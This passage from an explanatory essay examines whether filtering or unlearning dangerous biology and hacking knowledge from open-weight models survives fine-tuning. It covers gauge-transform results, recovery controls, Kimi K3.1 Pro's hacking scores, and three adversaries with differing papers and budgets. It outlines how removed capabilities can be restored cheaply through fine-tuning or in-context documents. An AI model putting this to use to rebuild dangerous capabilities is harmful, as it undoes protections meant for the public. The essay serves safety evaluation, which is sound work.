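A developer also cannot work out how much outside help would restore removed knowledge from the information in a model's weights. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) demonstrates this with two of the *Deep Ignorance* models. It applies a gauge transform, which changes the weights but leaves every output the same. For example, a language model multiplies some of its internal numbers, called queries, by others called keys. Making the queries eight times larger and the keys eight times smaller leaves the answers the same but changes how the model responds to further training. After the same short fine-tuning on 1,172 examples, a transformed copy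 of the filtered model scored 8.7 points higher on unseen biology questions than the original. A copy of the unfiltered model, transformed with a different factor, scored 17.3 points lower than its original.

The transform in the second result would be a weak defence, because an attacker could reverse it before starting and would choose whichever version learns fastest. The paper also constructs a mathematical example in which a single fine-tuning step restores the removed ability even though filtering was complete. So a model could meet Deeb and Roger's definition exactly and still need very little training to recover the ability.

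### Teaching or uncovering

If a model answers biology questions after fine-tuning on biology papers, the papers may have taught it the answers or brought out answers it already had. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports both for models trained on biological sequences, where some filtered knowledge came back with minimal effort and some was still there despite the filtering.

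How much a developer can promise about removal depends on whether fine-tuning uncovers knowledge still in the model or adds it back. If the knowledge is still there, almost any data may be enough to recover it, so the developer can't rely on the adversary lacking the right papers. Otherwise, the adversary has to supply the knowledge. For an adversary who already has the papers, the two cases differ only in how much effort recovery takes.

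One control is to fine-tune on text unrelated to the subject, as O'Brien and colleagues did with Wikipedia articles. Models whose only defence was circuit breaking quickly recovered their biology scores, so the knowledge must still have been there. The filtered models' scores didn't change. Deeb and Roger's test with independent facts applies the same logic to related material.

Another control is to give the reference model the same fine-tuning. If the unlearned model learns the removed knowledge faster, it probably kept some of it. But the gauge transform shows that two models can learn at different speeds even when they contain the same information, so a small difference in speed is weak evidence.

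The first control can also mislead when the subject depends on a general skill. Maiwald and colleagues took the largest filtered protein model, which had never seen a viral protein, and fine-tuned it on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its rank correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's starting score. The gain came from getting better at predicting mutations, since the model had no knowledge of viral sequences to recover. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead. That remaining gap is better evidence of what the viral data contributed.

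Scores can rise for reasons other than restored knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues trained models on biology documents deliberately filled with errors, the filtered models often did better on the biology test. If the errors were thorough, the documents couldn't have taught correct facts. The team suspects that the models had learned enough biological language to exploit patterns in the questions. Such patterns were common in the original benchmark, where always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The team also checked whether the filtered models were just unfamiliar with multiple-choice questions by training both filtered and unfiltered models on 98,764 examples from other subjects. Both gained about 2 points, and the gap between them remained.

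### Hacking and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Removing a subject is harder when the model can rebuild it from skills the developer wants to keep. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the 33% its predecessor scored.

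Filtering therefore prevented 9.5 points of the 57.5-point gain the model would otherwise have made, about a sixth. Whether this counts as removal depends on the comparison, since Kimi K3.1 Pro is somewhat worse at hacking than it would have been without the filter but far better than the model it replaced. The filter's effect was most likely small because breaking into software draws heavily on ordinary programming, which Moonshot had every reason to keep. A participant in the discussion under *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (O'Brien, 2026) calls the results on Moonshot's private benchmarks "pretty weak".

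The scores describe the model before any fine-tuning. An adversary satisfied with 81% can use it as it is. Recovering the missing 9.5 points would take some work, and adversaries have been able to download the weights and try since November 2026.

### One model, three adversaries

Consider the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model in the hands of three people who want it to answer the biology questions.

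The first person has no biology papers. He can question the model and fine-tune it on Wikipedia, but its answers stay close to chance. For him the knowledge is absent, as far as the experiments show. When the study came out, Stephen Casper, one of its lead researchers, told the University of Oxford (2025) that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts", which fairly describes this person's position.

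The second has the papers but no money for computing. He pastes the right abstract into the prompt, and the model answers almost as well as if nobody had filtered its training data. This may not help him much, because he could read the abstract himself. O'Brien and colleagues likewise argued in a 2025 footnote that a model with a search tool would offer limited uplift to someone who could use the same tool directly.

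O'Brien has since changed his mind. In his 2026 post he writes that he based his earlier view on the chatbots of summer 2025. He knows how to code, yet he now gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. A model that can carry out long tasks may greatly help even someone who has all the documents and understands them. A test that only measures whether a model can find an answer in an abstract would miss this help.

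The third person has the papers and about $50. He can raise the model's score by fine-tuning, though a single run like the one in the study would leave it below the unfiltered model's. If he also puts the papers in the prompt, none of the defences the team tested will stop him. With the largest protein model and the viral sequences, a slightly bigger budget would have been enough for a full recovery. Removing the knowledge from the model therefore causes him only a modest delay and expense.

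A developer could truthfully promise that the first person will stay ignorant, provided the promise says that it covers only people without the papers. The papers in the experiment were ordinary scientific publications, so getting them takes little more than a library search. Few people could obtain an unpublished method, so filtering would protect much better in that case. O'Brien now thinks that he presented the 2025 results too favourably and that filtering alone is not enough for open weights. He wants developers to find ways to stop a model from learning or reasoning about dangerous material in the prompt, which he thinks will take new science rather than more of the known techniques.
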